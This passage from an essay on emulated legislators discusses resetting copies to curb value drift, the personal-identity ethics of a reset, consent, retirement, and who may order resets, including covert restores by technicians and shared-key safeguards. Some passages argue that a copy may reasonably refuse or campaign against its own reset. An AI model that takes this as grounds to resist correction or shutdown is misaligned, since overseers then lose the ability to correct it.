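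The office could turn this problem into a test by giving each fresh copy the evidence that changed a predecessor's mind, but withholding the predecessor's conclusion until the copy had reached its own. Suppose the legislator resets every five subjective years, and each copy reads a selection of the justice committee's case files in a different order. If accidents such as the order of the witnesses would turn three in ten copies towards longer prison sentences, the chance that at least six of the eight copies in a term would change sides by accident is about 1 percent. Six copies changing sides would therefore be good evidence that the files themselves were persuasive.

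## What a reset does to the official, and who may order one

A reset gives the office back to the person the voters chose, but it also stops a copy that may have lived for decades since the scan. If technicians reset the 10x legislator at the end of its term, they stop a mind with 90 years of memories and start one with only the first 50. Whether the rules may allow this, and what the outgoing copy is owed in return, depends on what that copy loses.

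### Death, forgetting or neither

Some sleeping pills do something similar on a small scale. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes pills that erased his memory of the last half-hour before he fell asleep. During that half-hour he still remembered his whole past, but if he solved a practical problem, he had to write himself a letter about it, as if to another person. A serving copy that writes hand-over notes is in the same position, except that the period it will forget may have lasted 40 years.

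Parfit argued that the psychological links between earlier and later selves are what matters in survival. Shulman quotes his definitions of two kinds of link. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or acting on an old intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 90 may remember little of being ten, but she remembers being 70, and at 70 she remembered being 50, and so on back to childhood.

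The serving copy and the fresh copy each have an unbroken chain of continuity back to the day of the scan, but this does not connect them to each other. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, explains that continuity runs along a chain in only one direction of time, so two people who both continue the same earlier person need not continue each other. The fresh copy is therefore more like a twin who stayed at the point where their lives divided, and is not the serving copy's future.

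After one day in office, the serving copy differs from a fresh copy by only a day's experience. After 40 years, the fresh copy lacks 44 percent of the serving copy's memories, and on a typical personality trait the two may differ by three-quarters as much as strangers do. Parfit (1987) imagines a dying man whose exact replica promises him to look after his children and write the book he has planned. On Parfit's view, the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. A reset after 40 years offers the serving copy much less, because the fresh copy would start from where the serving copy was 40 years earlier. It would not know the friends the serving copy had made since, or want to finish a book the serving copy had started in that time.

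Hanson expects emulations to be relaxed about ending copies that have worked for a few hours, and to ask "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?" Shulman says that, on some views, replacing an emulation with last night's copy is no worse than waking after a night of drinking with no memory of it. These comparisons are persuasive when the loss is one evening, but most people would regard losing 40 years as a catastrophe. Hanson's emulations also descend mostly from a small number of humans who suit that way of life, while voters would choose a legislator for other reasons.

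In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which operators restore them from a backup without the memories made since. He says death is bad because it irreversibly stops experience and identity, and because it may also involve suffering. The older the backup, the more of the person is lost. Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, asks what would follow if a person's backup were ten years old, or dated from childhood. A childhood backup would save almost nothing of the adult.

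Even someone who thinks that deletion is death might accept it for a cause. Shulman's example is a soldier who would die for her country many times over if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. This might console a copy that has stayed close to its original. But if examiners order a reset because the copy has drifted, the reset is meant to remove the commitments the copy now cares about, and nobody will take them up.

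Philosophers disagree about simpler cases than this. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, though not all of them answered every question. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for those who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does a person survive if a digital emulation replaces the brain? | Death, 54% | Survival, 27% |
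| Does a person survive a teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter? | Death, 40% | Survival, 35% |
| What makes someone the same person over time? | Psychological facts, 44% | Biological facts, 19%; some further fact, 15% |

None of these questions concerns a reset. But a philosopher who thinks that a person doesn't survive even as an up-to-date emulation would hardly think that an official survives as a copy 40 years out of date. Some may have answered "death" because they doubt that an emulation would be conscious, and if it isn't, a reset harms nobody. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, and that uploading can be a form of survival, like waking from a coma. Anyone who agrees with them has to take the loss of the serving copy seriously.

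Rule-writers may not need to decide whether to call a reset a death. Parfit imagines that surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a different body. The man cannot be identical to both of the resulting people, but his relation to each contains everything that matters in survival. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters, and that the question of which person, if either, is the original man can have no true answer, even for somebody who knows all the facts. It is clear enough that in a reset the serving copy loses its memories since the scan, its friendships, its plans and any further experience.

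People who agree on those facts can still disagree about how often to reset. Resetting the 10x legislator after each year it experiences would stop 40 copies over the term, each losing one year, while a single reset at the end would stop one copy that loses 40 years. If stopping any copy is a death, yearly resets are far worse. If the harm is proportional to the experience lost, the two schedules are about equally bad. If losing one year is less than a fortieth as bad as losing 40, as the sleeping pill example suggests, yearly resets are better.

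Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose scheme for Forethought relies on resets, warn that frequent resets would have "severe ethical problems if applied to human minds". They add that designers might build AI systems that resets would not harm, and that the methods need study anyway because unscrupulous people might use them. An emulation of a human legislator has a human mind, so their warning applies to it.

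### Whether the legislator can agree in advance

Consent given before the scan may not settle the ethical problem of resets. Even if the original agreed to them and the copy remembers agreeing, the copy may refuse decades later.

In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his socialist ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and asks her to promise that she never will, even if he asks her to. He tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. A politician who agrees to resets similarly asks her voters to hold her to that agreement, even if she later asks them to release her from it.

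The copy, however, risks its own future, whereas the Russian risks only his land. People can generally bind themselves in advance to give up property or leave an office, but a patient can withdraw consent to an operation until it begins. The original also risks less than she seems to, because she goes on living after the scan whatever happens to the copy.

Examiners could reduce this last problem by asking the copy for consent again on its first day, before it takes office. It would still be almost exactly the person who signed, but it would now know that it was the one facing reset. If it refused, it should not take the seat, but someone would still have to support it.

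Bostrom and Shulman think an AI capable of informed consent should not work without it, but they don't regard consent as a reliable safeguard. Someone may engineer an AI to consent, or an unusually compliant individual may copy itself until the copies form a huge exploited class. An office that trained 20 copies and kept one could easily end up with the copy that minded resets least. Parties might also prefer candidates who were indifferent to being stopped, which would give voters a legislature with unusual attitudes to death.

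A refusal is also poor evidence of drift, since a copy that had kept all its original values might still want to live. If examiners treated reluctance as evidence of drift, no serving copy could safely object to any part of the procedure.

An agreement signed at 50 seems a good enough reason to take away the copy's seat, since officials routinely accept limits on their time in office. It is a much weaker reason to delete the copy. The rules can therefore give the fresh copy the vote and let the outgoing copy continue somewhere else.

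### What to do with the outgoing copy

Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, expects that some copies made for a single task could retire afterward to a pleasant virtual life at very slow speed. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, a retired copy at a hundredth of human speed needs only a thousandth of the computing power of a 10x legislator. Retiring all 40 copies from a term with yearly resets would add 4 percent to the cost of running the office. At human speed, the retired copies would together need four times as much computing power as the serving copy.

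| Treatment of the outgoing copy | Computing power, compared with the 10x legislator | What the copy loses | Can anyone undo the reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | Everything since the scan, and its future | No |
| Storage | None, apart from the storage itself | Its future, unless somebody restarts it | Yes |
| Retirement at a hundredth of human speed | 0.1% | Its office and most contact with living humans | Yes |
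| Retirement at human speed | 10% | Its office | Yes |

Slow retirement would isolate the copy, a harm that the computing figures don't include. At a hundredth of human speed, 50 calendar years pass in six months of the copy's life. The original and everyone else it knew in the district would be dead before it had settled in, so its only lasting company would be other slow emulations. Retirement at human speed would let it live among its former constituents again, and a 10x office that reset only once a term could supply the computing power for that.

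A retired copy also remembers confidential business. The rules could let it publish its views but forbid it to talk privately with the fresh copy, as they do during a hand-over. Otherwise the retired copy would lose its vote but be better placed than anyone else in the district to lobby its replacement.

Storing a copy is cheaper than keeping it running. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of today's most advanced AI systems permanently save each system's full state when they end it, and suggest spending about 0.1 percent of the budget on this. A stored copy experiences nothing, but its loss is no longer irreversible, and irreversibility was one of Sandberg's reasons for calling death bad. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that copying an emulation and later turning it off is in a sense killing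 a person. One commenter there guessed that people would come to feel a strong difference between "he's dead" and "he's not running".

Storage differs from deletion, for the copy, only if somebody eventually restarts it. The rules should set a date, perhaps the end of the calendar term, when technicians must restart each stored copy and ask what it wants. They should also protect the record from thieves, who could run the copy and do whatever they liked to it. Schwitzgebel argues that a villain who deletes a person's backup has wronged that person even if the backup is never needed. Storing a former official carelessly would be a similar wrong.

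Short terms without resets avoid most of these difficulties. Under a budget of running hours, the copy lives five and a half years in a term and then retires with a pension of computing time. The office loses the experience that a 40-year official would have had, and society gains a second version of the same person with no house, job or marriage. But nobody has to stop a mind against its will. Bostrom and Shulman propose treating digital minds so that they are likely to approve of having come into existence, and a legislator that retires after five years seems much more likely to approve than one that faces deletion.

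### How resets can keep a ruler or a creed in place

Authoritarian governments have often changed when leaders died. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. It also cites Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both claims may be right, since many dictators fall to coups or revolts long before old age. But Forethought notes that coups often succeed because soldiers or security forces join them or stand aside. A ruler who staffed those forces with copies of a loyal officer and kept resetting them, as Shulman's scheme would allow, would remove that danger as well as ageing.

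Karnofsky describes how, in a society of emulations, the head of a government that had turned authoritarian could program the virtual world to return everything, including the citizens, to an earlier state whenever someone else was about to take power. Only people outside the virtual world could then change the regime, by hacking or destroying the computers. The same mechanism could prevent any dictator from taking power or permanently protect basic rights. Karnofsky still finds the idea disturbing, and thinks that using it hastily could leave a large population in a badly flawed society for a very long time.

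One legislator whom voters can replace every four years is a far smaller danger, but the danger grows if a party can nominate the same saved copy at every election. The candidate would always be 50, with the same beliefs and a famous name, and could still be running a century after the scan. Voters could reject it each time, but younger politicians in the party would have little chance to offer them an alternative. A simple remedy is to limit how many calendar years any saved copy may be used to produce office-holders, perhaps to 12.

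Resets can also erase moral learning that voters would have welcomed. An office that kept restoring the Robert Byrd of 1964, who filibustered the Civil Rights Act, would keep losing his later regret for it. If each copy ran for five subjective years before being reset, and each came to think solitary confinement cruel after visiting prisons, the office would reach that view eight times in a term and never act on it for long.

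Forethought suggests that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. At elections for the legislator's office, voters could keep the serving copy, return to the old saved one, or approve the serving copy's mind as the new saved copy from which later resets would start. The saved copy would then change only with voters' approval. Bostrom and Shulman propose a related safeguard, in which earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto changes to it after seeing their effects. In a public office, such a veto should be advisory, because the earlier self might reject a lesson that voters had come to accept.

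### Who could order a reset

Anyone who can order a reset can threaten the official with it. Many constitutions protect legislators from arrest during sessions so that a government cannot remove its critics before a vote. Resetting an emulated critic would be harder to notice than an arrest, because the seat would remain occupied and the fresh copy would not remember the dispute.

Nobody can make that threat under a fixed schedule, because the law sets the date before anyone knows what the copy will think. But people can plan around a fixed date. If resets came every five calendar weeks, a minister under investigation could delay handing over documents until the legislator who understood the case had gone. The copy would also know its last day, and might spend its final months granting favours, like a politician who cannot run again. Setting each reset at a random time, say four to six weeks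 after the last, would make both tactics harder.

A court could hear evidence for an unscheduled reset, listen to the copy's defence and publish its reasons. But a government that appoints the judges could present political opposition as mental change. The test scores and thresholds described earlier would make this harder. Courts also work slowly compared with the copy, so, as in a recall, the judges should pause the copy whenever it is not giving evidence. If the judges were themselves fast emulations, they would need checking for drift too.

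Voters have the best claim to order a reset, since they chose the person. They can already remove a copy by recall, and they might prefer a reset because it keeps the politician they liked. But a majority could misuse the power to punish a copy for keeping an unpopular promise, or to make it forget a scandal that embarrassed their party. Storing the outgoing copy would at least let the losing side call it as a witness.

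If emulations can vote, the legislator's 40 retired copies might vote together on whether to reset the next one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, but the retired copies would have been made legally. One commenter in the reading group wanted all copies of a person to share a single vote, but suggested letting sufficiently different copies apply to vote separately, up to a yearly quota. A retired official with 40 years of its own experience would have a strong case for a separate vote.

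The original knows the person in the saved copy better than anyone else, but she should not be able to order a reset alone. If she could reset the copy at will, it would answer to her, and she would in effect hold the seat herself. Anyone who wanted the copy's vote could bribe or threaten her. She might also want a reset for private reasons, such as stopping the copy from revealing something they both remember doing before the scan. She could reasonably have the right to request a review, with her reasons published.

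The people who run the computers have the most dangerous power, because they could reset the copy without any order. If the copy found evidence of corruption on a Tuesday of its own time, a technician could restore the version saved on Monday evening, delete the evidence and adjust the clock. Two lost subjective days are less than five calendar hours at 10x, so few humans outside would notice the gap, and the copy would keep working without knowing that it had lost anything. The examiners' tests would not detect such a reset, because it removes knowledge without changing values.

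Parfit could trust his letter because nobody else wanted it to disappear, but the legislator would need other people to keep its record. Bostrom and Shulman want several parts of society to supervise AI security and military forces jointly, to prevent coups. The same principle would suit the computers that run officials. Starting any saved copy could require keys held by the court, the legislature and the opposition, and each could keep its own log of when the official was running. The official could also send a short daily entry to a newspaper or a rival party, sealed until needed, so that it could later check what it had known.

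Even with honest technicians, resets can erase opposition to the reset rule. Suppose a copy concludes after ten years in office that resets are wrong and starts to campaign against them. The next reset replaces it with a successor that accepts the rule, as the copy did on the day of the scan. A chamber of such officials might never repeal the rule, however many of them came to oppose it during their service. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making permanent choices early, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. The law that permits resets should therefore expire every few calendar years unless human voters renew it after hearing from the retired copies that lived under it.
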